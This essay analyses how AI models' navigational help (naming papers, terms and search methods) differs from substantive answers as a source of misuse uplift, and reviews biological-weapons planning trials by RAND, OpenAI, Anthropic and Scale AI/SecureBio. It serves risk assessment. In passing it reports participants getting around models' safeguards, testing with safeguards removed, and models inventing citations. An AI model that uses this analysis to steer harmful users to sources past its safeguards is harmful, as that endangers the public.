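# Telling users where to look: help with finding information as a source of AI misuse risk

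## How pointing to a source differs from giving an answer

Large language models are computer programs, trained on vast amounts of text, that reply to questions in ordinary language. People use them (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known) for explanations, for programming, and increasingly for questions they once typed into a search engine. Much of what the models can discuss is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Developers and governments therefore try to estimate misuse risk, the chance that a model helps someone do serious harm.

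The usual measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Those resources include search engines, libraries and perhaps knowledgeable friends, so uplift trials often have an internet-only control group, whose members can search the web but not use a language model. If that group does as well as the group using the model, the model has added nothing, even if its replies look alarming.

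Both substantive answers and navigational help can produce uplift. A substantive answer gives the user the content itself, whether an explanation, a plan, a set of steps or a diagnosis of what went wrong. Navigational help consists of naming sources, technical terms or search methods, or judging which sources are worth reading, without stating what they contain. A physics teacher mostly gives substantive answers, while a reference librarian mostly gives navigational help. How much of the uplift comes from each matters in practice because a safeguard that removes dangerous instructions from a model's replies would not affect a reply that only names a textbook.

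### Five kinds of navigational help

Suppose a woman lives beside a new footbridge that hums when the wind picks up, and she wants to know why. The likely cause is vortex shedding, a term she has never heard.

A substantive answer would explain how wind makes the railing hum. When wind passes a thin bar, eddies form behind it, first on one side and then on the other, and push the bar back and forth. For a round bar, the number of cycles per second is about 0.2 times the wind speed divided by the bar's thickness. A wind of 10 metres a second across railing wires 5 millimetres thick gives about 400 cycles a second, which is easily audible, and the hum grows loud if the wires naturally vibrate near that rate. Pure navigational help contains none of this explanation. Navigational help comes in five kinds.

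The simplest way to point someone to a source is to name it. In early 2008, a new hospital car park in Christchurch, New Zealand, drew complaints about a noise like a finger rubbing the rim of a crystal glass. *An Investigation into Wind Generated Aero-Acoustic Tones*, by Ibbotson, Cambridge and Pearse, traced the noise to the steel bars of the balustrades. If a woman asks a friend what causes the noise and the friend gives her only that title, the friend hasn't explained it, and she still has to find the paper and make sense of two dense pages of acoustics.

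Supplying the technical term takes even fewer words. In 2020, the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco began making sounds in high winds while contractors were fitting a new railing with thinner bars. *Approve Actions Relative to Reducing Wind Induced Sound* (Eberle, Bauer-Furbush and Mulligan, 2021), a staff report to the bridge's board, attributes one of the two tones to "Parker modes". The phenomenon is named after a researcher who published on it in 1967, so nobody could guess the term from hearing the noise. Some terms explain more than others, though. "Parker modes" is only a label, but "vortex shedding" partly explains what it names, and here the distinction between pointing and answering is least clear.

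Devising a search means choosing which words to combine, which collections to try, and in what order. The San Francisco engineers wrote about "pickets" and "wind induced sound", while the Christchurch engineers wrote about "balusters" and "aero-acoustic tones". The query "humming footbridge" shares no word with either title. An experienced searcher would pair several names for the bar with several names for the noise, move from the open web to an index of acoustics journals, and follow reference lists back from the first relevant result.

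Once the woman has a list of results, someone can rank them for her. The list mixes news stories, forum threads and wind-tunnel studies, and advice to start with the tests on a full-size railing could save her an evening. Whoever gives that advice has to know what the documents contain, but doesn't have to tell her any of it.

The last kind is ruling out dead ends. Anyone who searches for wind and bridges soon finds the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which Eberle and colleagues attribute to flutter, a twisting of the deck that grows with the wind. The collapse has little to do with a humming railing, so "skip everything about Tacoma Narrows" is useful navigational help. Ruling out a possible cause of the hum is different, because whether it is a dead end depends on the bridge. Ibbotson and colleagues suspected standing waves of air between the bars and calculated that these would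 sound at 1,814 hertz. They measured nothing at that frequency and judged vortex shedding the most likely cause, although its predicted frequency did not fit well either. On the Golden Gate Bridge, however, standing waves between the bars did contribute to the higher tone, at about 1,100 hertz. A model that told the woman which case was hers would be diagnosing her bridge, which is a substantive answer.

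### Why finding is hard when everything is public

All the documents in the footbridge example are free on the web, but the woman may still fail to reach them. The simplest reason is that people use different words for the same thing. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, collected the words that people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. If a share *p* of people prefers a given word, two people both choose it with probability *p*², and the sum of these probabilities over *n* words is at least 1/*n*. A match rate below one in five therefore generally means that more than five words are in use for each object. A system that accepts only its designer's favourite word will fail 80 to 90 percent of the time in many common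 situations. The paper's remedy was to list each thing under many aliases, which could raise success three- to fivefold, according to a passage from its introduction quoted by Durusau (2010) in *Topic Maps and the "Vocabulary Problem"*.

Experience in searching does not solve the problem. Bates (1996), in *Human, Database, and Domain Factors in Content Indexing and Access*, cites a study in which pairs of experienced searchers worked on identical real queries. Their formulations were identical in 1.5 percent of 800 comparisons, and the overlap in terms was a quarter or less in 56 percent. She also ran a small test on AltaVista, a search engine of the time, using four reasonable wordings of one question about free speech on the internet. The first ten results for each wording gave forty different addresses in total. She suggests that people rarely notice the problem because a search that returns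 300 hits feels like success, and the thousands of documents under other names never appear.

Search engines now match synonyms far better than in 1996, so her counts surely overstate the trouble for everyday topics. The trouble persists in specialised collections. *From keywords to semantics* (Halstead, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers looking for existing datasets still have to guess the exact wording that other researchers used. The 27 people in its focus groups expected language models to let them start from the question itself, and thought that newcomers to a field would benefit. The study did not test these expectations by timing or scoring searches. Participants also said that when they are unsure where to look, they currently ask colleagues and experts. This kind of navigational help is presumably much harder to get for someone who cannot admit what he wants the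 information for.

Differences in wording are the lesser part of the problem. In *ASK for Information Retrieval*, Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) argued that people looking for information are often in an "anomalous state of knowledge": they know there is a gap but can't specify what would fill it. They can describe only what Bates calls "the fringes of a gap in knowledge". Search systems at the time worked by best match, returning the text most similar to the request. But a document sets out what its author knows, while a request tries to describe what the asker doesn't know, so there is little reason for the two to look alike. If the woman suspects a loose bolt, she will type "loose bolt" and get a page about loose bolts, even if the fault lies elsewhere.

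Of the 35 people whose problems Belkin and colleagues studied, only two had needs for which best-match search seemed suitable. That figure reflects the researchers' own judgment in a design study, not a measured failure rate. They proposed a dialogue in which the system shows something, the person reacts, and the search changes in response. A conversation with a language model has much the same form. The woman describes the glassy note, answers the model's question about whether the pitch rises as the wind picks up (on the Golden Gate Bridge, the low tone rose and the high one hardly changed), and has the term within a few exchanges. She may well keep using it, since Susan Brennan, who studied word choice in conversation, found that people talking with computer systems often adopt the systems' terms. If that holds for chatbots, one short exchange could improve all her later searches on an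 ordinary search engine, and a test limited to the chat would miss the effect.

Search is difficult for models too. In *GISA* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that look things up, failures at the search stage made up 49.2 percent of all errors. This figure is a share of errors, not an error rate, and it describes systems from the beginning of 2026. *GISA* also compared one model with human searchers and found that the people dug deeper into the results they had, while the model kept issuing new queries.

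A person with a harmful purpose may face an even wider gap, because he may not have decided what to look for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2009) catalogues ways in which true information can lead to harm. Specific details such as a blueprint create a data hazard, and a general idea can create an idea hazard even without details. An attention hazard is the risk created by drawing attention to potent information that is already known. Bostrom argues that because there are countless ways of doing harm, an adversary "faces a vast search task" in working out which would serve him best, and anyone who directs him to a few potent ones shortens that search. Pointing to a published idea can therefore still add risk, since the idea may be one among thousands in the open literature.

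In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), the biologist Kevin Esvelt deliberately gave no citations for one paragraph. He wrote that each link to hazardous information that is already public may seem nearly harmless, but that together the links eventually make dangerous technical details accessible to everyone.

Bostrom himself warns, however, that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment may conclude that the idea is valuable. A model's conspicuous refusal could conceivably have the same effect. The category could also become too broad, since almost any remark about a dangerous field draws some attention to it. A post for the research group Convergence Analysis suggests speaking only of a "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm. Pointers also help honest people,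 and *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) advises weighing how much new information would help good actors as well as bad ones.

These are arguments, not measurements, and Bostrom says he does not try to determine how common or how serious the harms are. His argument is also mainly about choosing a goal. A user who asks about a particular subject has already chosen one and still has to find the documents.

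### How much time a shortlist saves

A little arithmetic shows how long that search can take. Put *N* documents in random order, *k* of them useful, and let a reader go through them one at a time until the first useful one. The useful documents divide the *N* − *k* useless ones into *k* + 1 runs: one before the first useful document, one after the last, and the rest in between. Because the order is random, every run has the same expected length, (*N* − *k*)/(*k* + 1). The reader gets through the first run and then reads one document more, so the expected number of documents is

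(*N* − *k*)/(*k* + 1) + 1 = (*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1).

Suppose the woman has 200 documents on bridges, wind and noise, only one of which explains her hum, and she spends 15 minutes on each. She will read 100.5 of them on average to find it, which takes about 25 hours. With a shortlist of five that includes the right one, she will read three on average, which takes 45 minutes. If nine of the 200 were useful, she would read only about 20 on average to find one, which would take about five hours. A shortlist of five with one useful document would then save her a little over four hours, compared with more than 24 in the first case. Both collections are equally public, but the shortlist saves more time when useful documents are rarer.

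The time saved also depends on how often the shortlist is right. Suppose, as before, that only one document is useful, but that the list of five includes it only four times in five. When the list fails, she reads five useless documents and then starts on the other 195, for an expected total of 103. Averaged over good and bad lists, she reads 23 documents, which takes nearly six hours instead of 45 minutes. That is still about 19 hours less than she would need unaided, so an adviser whose lists fail one time in five saves her about a fifth less time than one whose lists are always right.

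The model is crude and can overestimate or underestimate the length of a search. Search engines do not return results in random order, so a real search is usually shorter than the formula gives. But the formula also assumes that the reader recognises a useful document when she reads it. Someone in the state that Belkin and colleagues describe may read the right paper without recognising it and move on, which makes the search longer.

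### How far pointing can raise the chance of success

Finding the explanation does not stop the hum. The Golden Gate engineers knew the cause after their first wind-tunnel tests in the autumn of 2020. According to Eberle and colleagues, their consultants then tested twenty combinations of clip and damping material, each at eleven wind speeds and ten angles, before the staff recommended fitting about 26,000 aluminium clips. A rough way to separate the stages is to write the chance of success as a product:

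P(success) = P(find) × P(understand, given found) × P(carry out, given understood).

Perfect pointing raises the first factor, P(find), to 1 and leaves the other two unchanged, so it multiplies the chance of success by 1/P(find). Imperfect pointing multiplies it by less. If people would find the material unaided with probability 0.2, pointing can raise their chance of success at most fivefold, compared with 1.11-fold if that probability is 0.9. If the other two factors are 0.5 and 0.1, perfect pointing raises the overall chance from 1 to 5 percent in the first case and from 4.5 to 5 percent in the second.

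P(find) depends on how long the user is willing to search as well as on the collection. A user who reads for ten hours at 15 minutes a document gets through 40 documents. If one document in a collection of 200 is useful, P(find) = 40/200 = 0.2. If nine are useful, P(find) is about 0.87, and perfect pointing can then improve success by no more than 15 percent. So a trial that gives its control group an afternoon may find a large benefit from pointing that would have disappeared if the group had had a month.

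The same reasoning applies to the other factors. If P(understand) is 0.5, a perfect explanation can at most double the chance of success. If P(carry out) is 0.1, help at that stage could raise it up to tenfold, though much of what the stage requires may be tacit knowledge, which is gained by practice and hard to convey in writing. The stages also aren't fully independent. Advice to read a beginner's chapter before a journal article raises the chance of understanding as well as the chance of finding, so the total gain can exceed 1/P(find). Practical work can also send people back to an earlier stage, as when the first set of clips fails and they have to search again.

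So far the factors have been the same for everyone. In reality they vary with a person's skill, so a group's average P(find) can be badly misleading. The table shows two populations, each made up of two halves that differ. The average P(find) is 0.5 in both, which suggests that perfect pointing would double success. "Later steps" is the chance of both understanding and carrying out.

| | P(find) | Later steps | Success unaided | Success with perfect pointing |
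|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Skills go together** | | | | |
| Trained half | 0.9 | 0.45 | 40.5% | 45% |
| Untrained half | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Everyone | 0.5 | | 20.3% | 22.7% |
| **Skills come apart** | | | | |
| Good with tools, poor at searching | 0.1 | 0.45 | 4.5% | 45% |
| Good at searching, poor with tools | 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.36% | 0.4% |
| Everyone | 0.5 | | 2.4% | 22.7% |

Pointing raises overall success by a factor of only 1.12 when the people who search well are also the people who can do the work. The untrained half improves tenfold but still almost never succeeds. When the people who can do the work search badly, pointing raises overall success more than ninefold. Nearly all of that gain goes to people like a metalworker who could silence the railing in a day if somebody gave her the words to look up. The effect of pointing therefore depends on P(find) among people who could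 manage the later steps, and a trial made up only of novices or only of experts cannot measure this.

Disagreements about navigational help are in large part disagreements about the size of these factors. Four views are worth testing against the evidence:

1. Finding is the main barrier, so a model that names the right sources and terms provides most of the uplift even if it explains nothing.
2. Answers and troubleshooting matter more, because people can usually get hold of the documents and then fail to understand them or to work out what went wrong.
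3. Hands-on skill matters most, and neither a pointer nor a page of explanation does much for someone who has never done the work.
4. Public information adds no risk, since anyone determined enough could have found it without a model.

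## Planning trials that compare the internet with the internet plus a model

The simplest way to test whether a model would help someone do serious harm is to have people plan the harm on paper and then grade the plans. Participants do no laboratory work, so a planning trial can measure how well they find and understand material, but not whether they could carry out their plans. Much of the early evidence on uplift comes from such trials, most of them about biological weapons.

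One of the earliest studies had no comparison group. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-hour exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students and instructors without scientific training, in three groups of three or four, asked chatbots, including GPT-4, how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate viruses, outlined how a laboratory would make them, and linked to published protocols and to papers that had used them. They also directed the students to commercial suppliers and contract laboratories.

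Most of this help was direction, and only a little was explanation. The students ran out of time before they could ask a chatbot to walk them through a protocol. Soice and colleagues thought this hardly mattered because the published instructions were already so detailed, and they added that an expert would have picked the same ones. Their position is close to a pure form of the view that finding information is the main barrier. Kevin Esvelt, who conceived the exercise, had left the citations out of a paragraph in 2018 on similar grounds. Naming a supplier or a contract laboratory isn't strictly navigational help, since it leads to goods and labour instead of information, but a user gets it in the same way, by asking where to go.

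Nobody knows how much of this the students would have found without chatbots, because no group spent the hour with search engines alone, and the students who had chatbots could also search on their own devices. Soice and colleagues acknowledged that it was a qualitative classroom exercise, without repeated prompts or detailed records. In the same month, Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, called it an open question whether models were better than search engines at teaching dual-use topics. He thought they had the potential to be, because they can combine many sources, adapt the result to a non-expert, and bring up things the user did not know to ask about. This list mixes the two kinds of help. Combining and simplifying sources are ways of answering, but bringing up something the user had not considered may take only a technical term.

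### Two trials that found no clear advantage

In January 2024 two trials supplied the missing comparison. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a report for the policy institute RAND, describes a trial in which twelve teams of three played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One of the three could use only the internet, and the other two each had the internet plus one of two unnamed models from the summer of 2023. The recommended team had a strategist, someone with a background in biology and someone experienced with language models. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

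Four experts then scored the plans for biological feasibility and four others for operational feasibility, both from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The main measure, viability, was the geometric mean of the two scores (the square root of their product), so a plan strong in one and weak in the other scored lower than it would with a simple average.

| Average score (1–9) | Internet only | With model A | With model B |
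|---|---|---|---|
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 (+0.12, p = 0.87) | 2.96 (−0.56, p = 0.25) |
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 (−0.50, p = 0.68) | 3.13 (−1.00, p = 0.22) |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 (+0.88, p = 0.14) | 2.81 (−0.25, p = 0.56) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and no plan in any group scored high enough to be rated satisfactory. With the two models pooled, plans made with access to a model scored 0.22 points lower on viability than plans made without one (p = 0.64).

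Twelve teams are too few to establish much, though. The pooled comparison has a t-value of 0.49, which implies a standard error of about 0.45 and a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −1.2 to +0.8. The models could therefore have made plans a good deal worse or raised the average from 3.5 to 4.3. Mouton and colleagues estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. Sixteen times is closer, because the t-value grows with the square root of the sample size and has to quadruple to reach 1.96. The models' safeguards also interfered with the comparison. Model A refused many detailed questions, which sent its teams back to the web, so the trial partly measured a 2023 model's refusal rate.

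OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger trial, which tested individuals instead of teams. Fifty participants were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. Graders who did not know which participants had used the model scored each answer out of ten for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and asked participants how difficult they had found it.

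Accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher among the experts and 0.41 points higher among the students, though OpenAI suspected this partly reflected the length of model-written text. Innovation scores were low in every group.

None of the gains was significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. If five measures, five tasks and two cohorts are treated as fifty comparisons, the threshold falls to 0.001. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the accuracy difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It also argued that such corrections guard against false alarms, while missing a real danger may be the worse mistake in this field. OpenAI summarized the result as "at most a mild uplift", which seems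 fair.

The larger gain among experts is hard to interpret. The experts had a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards.

### How easily participants found the documents

Each task took participants about 20 to 30 minutes with or without GPT-4, and their difficulty ratings showed no significant difference and no clear trend. If finding documents had been most of the work, and GPT-4 had taken it over, the people who had the model should have finished sooner or at least found the tasks easier. OpenAI's researchers looked through the participants' query histories and noticed that people had found papers with step-by-step protocols, and even troubleshooting advice, more easily than expected. OpenAI concluded that laboratory access and expertise were more likely to be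 the bottleneck. P(find) was evidently high for people like these, so the 1/P(find) limit means that pointing them to documents could help only a little.

Some of RAND's evidence supports this. One team reported that its model "just saves time" and seemed to have nothing that wasn't in the literature. The highest score, 5.24, went to an extra team, added later, whose members were skilled at getting around models' safeguards but had no background in biology or operations. Mouton and colleagues credited the biological side of the team's plan mainly to diligent reading of the academic literature, with little help from the model. The score is somewhat inflated, because only four experts graded the plan and it didn't go through the panel discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. With half a point removed, it would rank second. Even so, people without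 biological training apparently found what they needed by searching and reading.

Two further teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, even though they had a model as well as the web. Every team could reach the same documents, so the gap must come from how people searched, how well they understood what they read, or what they chose to do with it. RAND's scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

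Pointing may still help, despite this evidence. The students in OpenAI's trial had a median age of 25 and were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, and its experts had doctorates. A complete novice may search much worse. The tasks were also short and specific, and nobody has to go through 200 documents to answer a half-hour question. The wording of a task can also give participants some of the pointers they need. The one example that OpenAI published names both the agent and the kind of procedure, which are the terms a searcher would need. If both groups get a task like that, the trial can't measure whether a model would have helped them find those terms.

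OpenAI found that people took the same total time to finish a task with GPT-4 as without it. This finding is also weaker than it sounds, because someone who finds a paper quickly can spend the minutes saved on writing more. Participants with GPT-4 did write longer answers, and they opened fewer web pages per question, so the model replaced some of their searching.

In OpenAI's setup, GPT-4 was also poor at directing people to sources. It had no browsing tool and could name only sources it had retained from training. The standard version often declined to give web addresses. The experts' version gave them, but sometimes for sources that did not exist. Following up an invented reference wastes time, so we can learn little from a trial with this model about how useful reliable references would be.

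Mouton and colleagues also support this sceptical conclusion with the chat logs, where they judged that the most troubling outputs "generally mirror information readily available on the internet". That doesn't settle whether the models helped teams find the information. One team was encouraged that its model had helped it find a dangerous toxin, and the researchers answered that public health websites and Wikipedia discuss it. This shows that the information was public, but not that the team would have picked out this toxin without help, which is the step that Bostrom's attention hazard concerns. The better support for RAND's conclusion is that the teams with models did not write better plans.

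### What an internet-only control can show

The comparison improved on the MIT exercise. But everyone in the treatment group receives whatever the model offers, including names of papers, explanations, summaries, drafts and corrections. The difference between the groups therefore measures the combined value of all this help.

Suppose two groups of neighbours try to explain the humming footbridge, one with only the internet and the other with a model as well. In the internet-only group, 40 percent find a paper with the explanation and half of those understand it, so 20 percent succeed. In the group with the model, 40 percent succeed. The model may have named the right paper, which raised P(find) from 0.4 to 0.8 and left P(understand) at 0.5. Or it may have named no papers but explained the paper to those who had already found it, which raised P(understand) from 0.5 to 1 and left P(find) at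 0.4. The trial's result is the same in both cases, but a rule against explanations would remove the entire gain in the second case and none of it in the first.

A finding of no difference is also ambiguous, because a model could give users good directions to sources but unreliable answers, and the two effects could cancel out. Some RAND teams that had model B said it readily gave them what they asked for, and some also said they had to check more and more of its output. One suggested that the checking might make the model "a net neutral".

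Records of how participants spent their time help only a little in telling whether a model pointed them to sources or answered their questions directly. OpenAI found that participants with GPT-4 opened fewer web pages, which could equally well mean that the model sent them straight to the right pages or that it made the pages unnecessary. To separate these explanations, a trial needs to vary pointers and answers independently, for instance by including a group that gets only pointers.

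The control condition has also become artificial. OpenAI disqualified anyone in its internet-only group who used a generative model, including those then being built into search engines. Today an ordinary results page often opens with generated text. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stated in 2025 that it measured success against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. That baseline is sensible for estimating how much language models have added altogether. However, a decision about releasing a developer's newest model may depend on how much that model adds to what the public already has, which is a smaller amount that this baseline does not isolate.

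### Larger gains from newer models

The null results of 2024 came from tests of old models. RAND's two systems date from the summer of 2023, and OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4 from June of that year. These results are not evidence that current models provide no uplift.

In 2025 Anthropic published a planning trial of Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25 percent (± 13), the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42 percent (± 11) and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent (± 13). Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus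 4. The uplift for the older Sonnet 3.7 had been 1.53 times.

The strength of the result depends on whether the ± figures are standard deviations or standard errors. The 38-point gap between Opus 4 and the control group is about six standard errors wide if they are standard deviations, but only about two if they are standard errors, which is still suggestive but much less secure. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so none would have worked as written.

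Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significantly to it. Opus 4 came close enough to the lower figure that the company released it with stricter protections as a precaution. No model could have reached the upper threshold in this trial, because the control group scored 25 percent and a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4. The ratio depends as much on the people in the control group as on the model, so two trials with different control groups can give very different ratios for the same plans.

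Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents the trial as an update to RAND's null result and attributes the change to better models. But the design had also changed. The participants used a model without safeguards, while RAND's teams had struggled with refusals. The piece also explains why Anthropic expects a model to be more useful than the web. The internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, and an advanced model might be "a guide to reliable information", a source of know-how that is otherwise hard to get, and an assistant that can analyse data. Guiding people to reliable information is navigational help, and it could help a lot in a field with many bad sources, but the trial doesn't show how many of the 38 points came from it.

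The OpenAI study observed that protocols were easy to find. That observation is about the web and the people searching it, so it has aged better than the study's result for GPT-4. If Anthropic's control group could find such documents just as easily, their score of 25 percent after up to two days suggests that they had trouble choosing among the documents, understanding them or fitting them together. In that case, little of the gain with Claude would come from naming documents, and more from judging and explaining them. This is a guess, because the two studies tested different people on different tasks. The participants with Claude could also use its Research tool, which searches the web and writes up what it finds, so they could have something looked up and explained in a single request.

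Trials like this were rare. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* compared seven developers and listed only one trial, Anthropic's, though it left out OpenAI's study of GPT-4. More evidence arrived in 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which reports on a trial by the company Scale AI and the nonprofit SecureBio, found that models substantially raised novices' scores. Most of the other new results come from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models.

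Anthropic ran two such trials for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, one on writing a virology protocol and one on planning a catastrophic biological scenario. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card, participants in the protocol trial averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. No participant produced a complete protocol. Participants did better with Opus 4.5 than with its successor, which hints that these averages are noisy.

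Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, includes a chemistry trial in which seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift over the internet-only group but gave no scores, and a control group of three is very small. In biology, five teams of three planned catastrophic scenarios and rated the model's help as moderate to high for most steps, but every plan still had critical gaps. Expert testers praised the model's knowledge of the literature and noted that its citations had become more accurate, although invented citations were still a recurring problem.

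The same system card has a result about time that contrasts sharply with OpenAI's. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop against an engineered disease. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but nobody did it without AI for comparison. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Specialists know what to read and what to ignore, so help with finding information may have contributed to this result. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the plant disease specialists came out marginally ahead.

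Experts who tried to develop dangerous scenarios with that model's help rated the uplift from 0 to 4. On the rubric in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. The biologists' median rating was 2, for specific information that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. These ratings compare the model with what each expert thought a search would find, and no group of people actually did the searching. They also merge the two kinds of help, because a model can get a 2 for saving an expert an hour by finding the right paper or for filling a gap with a good explanation.

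Anthropic's overall position is now very different from the conclusions of 2024. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the model could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". Taken literally, that means more than directions to public documents, because directions can only lead to something that already exists elsewhere.

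## A trial in which both groups were given the key paper

To test whether a model helps people by finding documents or by answering questions, a trial can give everyone the right document at the start. If people with a model then do no better than people without one, the model's usual advantage presumably lies in finding such documents. Scale AI and SecureBio unintentionally came close to running this test on one task in their trial of novices, published in February 2026.

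The trial had 57 participants. Ten had backgrounds mostly in subjects such as English literature, film and psychology, and 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and some programming experience, but none was an expert in biology. One group could search the internet. The other could also use several leading models of mid-2025, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received a third of the group's messages. The ten tasks came from eight sets of test material, with time limits from an hour and a half for a single question to 13 hours for the longest task. Every half hour, participants wrote down their best answer and how confident they were in it. All the work took place on a screen. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes the trial as a probe of "knowledge retrieval, reasoning, and protocol design", a description that covers both directing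 users to information and answering their questions.

### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

Participants with models averaged over 17 percent accuracy, compared with about 5 percent for the internet-only group. The researchers described them as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, repeats the figure in that form. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, and odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 5 percent means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which correspond to a success rate of 0.219/1.219, or about 18 percent. The success rate therefore rose roughly 3.5-fold. In general, if the control group succeeds at a rate *p*,

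ratio of success rates = odds ratio / (1 − *p* + *p* × odds ratio).

With *p* fixed at 5 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87 becomes about 2.4 to 5.3. The effect is still large and very unlikely to be due to chance. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) explains that an odds ratio always overstates a change in rates, and more so when the outcome is more common. The distortion is mild at 5 percent. On the trial's most improved task, average scores rose from 0.167 to 0.778, which is a factor of 4.7, but the odds would rise by a factor of more than 17.

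| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on troubleshooting virology experiments | 0.051 | 0.277 | 5.4 |
| Questions on working with human pathogens | 0.104 | 0.413 | 4.0 |
| A biological design problem solved with code | 0.167 | 0.778 | 4.7 |
| Long virology task, paper supplied | 0.582 | 0.534 | 0.9 |

On both sets of questions in the table, the novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet (0.222 on virology and 0.310 on pathogens). The novices with models mostly improved as the hours passed, but those with only the internet hardly did, so a few more hours of searching would probably not have closed the gap.

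These results don't show that the models helped by telling novices where to look. Many of the tasks were multiple-choice questions, which a novice can get right by copying the model's answer. The best model working alone often outscored the novices who had models to help them, by 0.492 to 0.253 on one set of molecular biology questions. People who deferred more to the models also tended to score higher. For tasks of this kind, the models' substantive answers are enough to explain the gain.

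### The task that came with its paper

The exception is the last row of the table, Long-Form Virology, a task in which participants had to design a multi-step protocol on a computer. Everyone first had two hours to study the central published paper on the method. Six subtasks followed in a fixed order, with one hour for the first and two hours for each of the others. The two groups' averages, 0.582 and 0.534, did not differ significantly. The researchers hypothesize that supplying the paper turned a task of "literature discovery" into one of "paper interpretation". Scale Labs says a little more firmly in its own summary of the trial that the paper "likely reduced the marginal benefit" of the models.

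The example of the neighbours and the humming footbridge shows why this matters. Without a model, half of the neighbours who found the right paper understood it, and the model doubled either P(find) or P(understand). If every neighbour were given the right paper, P(find) would be 1 for all of them. If the model had helped only with finding, both groups would then succeed 50 percent of the time. If it had helped only with understanding, the internet-only group would succeed 50 percent of the time and the group with the model 100 percent. The tie in Scale AI and SecureBio's trial looks like the case in which the model helped only with finding.

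Two details from the trial fit this reading. The researchers ran four models on the task by themselves, without giving them the paper, and the models consistently found and cited the right literature, so they could have pointed participants to it. One participant in the internet-only group wrote afterwards that a model seemed less necessary for this task than for others, because there was little information to retrieve or summarize.

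If this interpretation is right, a model that only named the paper would have given novices most of the help they needed with this task.

### Other explanations for the tie

The most serious gap is that no group did the task without the paper. We don't know how badly the internet-only group would have done without it, or whether the models would have given any advantage in that case. The researchers call the paper "canonical", so it may be easy to find. If 80 percent of the novices would have found it with an ordinary search, directing all of them to it could have raised their success by only a quarter. We can't learn much from the models' success in locating it either, because they were also searching the web.

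The internet-only scores on the other tasks, 5 or 10 percent, aren't comparable with scores on the long task, so they don't indicate how people would have done on it without the paper. The researchers marked the long task against a list of criteria and gave partial credit for a partly correct design, whereas the questions in the first two rows of the table earned credit only for exactly the right set of answers. Also, participants from outside science and engineering answered the question sets, while those with technical backgrounds did the long task.

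But the technical participants also did the coding problems, and on one of those the models raised the average score from 0.167 to 0.778, so the participants' background alone can't explain why the models failed to help with the virology task. This comparison is the best available support for the idea that the models didn't help there because both groups already had the key paper. It also counts against the view that finding information is the main barrier, because a model that can write code and reason about a design is useful for a coding problem even if there is no paper to find.

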